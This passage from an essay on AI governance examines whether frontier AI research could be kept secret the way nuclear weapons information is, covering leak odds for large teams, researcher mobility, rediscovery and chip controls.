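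An agreement to slow AI development might also require more openness. The United States and China would each want evidence that the other had stopped forbidden projects. Scher and colleagues therefore propose interviews with researchers, auditors inside some organizations and protection for whistleblowers. A government that made all its AI research secret would find it harder to show that it was complying.

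### AI research as born secret

The broadest option would make all frontier AI research born secret, like nuclear weapons information. Scher and colleagues cite the nuclear rule as a precedent but do not propose an equally broad rule for AI. Such a rule would also reverse NSDD-189's policy of normally leaving fundamental research unrestricted.

CIA staff respected nuclear secrecy in 1976, so at least some insiders can respect a born-secret rule. But people who handle bomb designs can see what they are protecting, while much AI research has everyday aims, such as making a chatbot answer faster. Researchers would learn very little from a secrecy marking that applied to all AI research.

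The rule would also cover people who had never agreed to keep secrets. A private scientist can create restricted nuclear information without meaning to, and American courts have not settled whether the government may then forbid her to publish it. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. AI would raise this question far more often. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge.

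Few of those people would know any particular secret, but even the leading companies may have too many researchers to keep one. If all 5,000 of them knew a secret and each independently had a 0.1 percent chance of disclosing it, the chance of it staying secret would be less than 1 percent. With only 300 people, the chance would be about 74 percent. Secrecy about one dangerous method inside a small team is therefore much more plausible than secrecy across the field.

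### Where the comparison with classification fails

Most AI researchers hold no clearance, so a new secrecy rule could apply to them mid-career and cover ideas they had worked out themselves. They would probably feel less obliged to obey than defense staff do. If so, broad AI restrictions would be harder to sustain than the history of classification suggests.

AI researchers can also leave for a competitor or a laboratory abroad and take their knowledge with them, whereas a weapons engineer has few lawful ways to do the same work for another country. US export law already treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring where former researchers work. Such measures might catch some violations, but they could also drive away people whose cooperation the government needs.

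Rediscovery is a bigger problem for secrets in AI research than for most government secrets, because many AI companies are working on the same problems with similar tools. A researcher who expects a rival to find her method within months may reasonably conclude that her silence achieves little. The US government had similar trouble with encryption, which its export rules treated as a military article until 1996. Leicht says the government failed because the technology was too hard for anyone to control.

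Leicht thinks AI will be easier to control because it depends on expensive, centralized infrastructure. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, so governments can restrict large-scale training even if many researchers consider the rules excessive. He worries about how much power this would give governments, and wants to divide it between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outside organizations.

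However, chip controls weaken as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a dangerous model keeps falling by two-thirds a year, governments will have to depend more on researchers' willingness to keep quiet.
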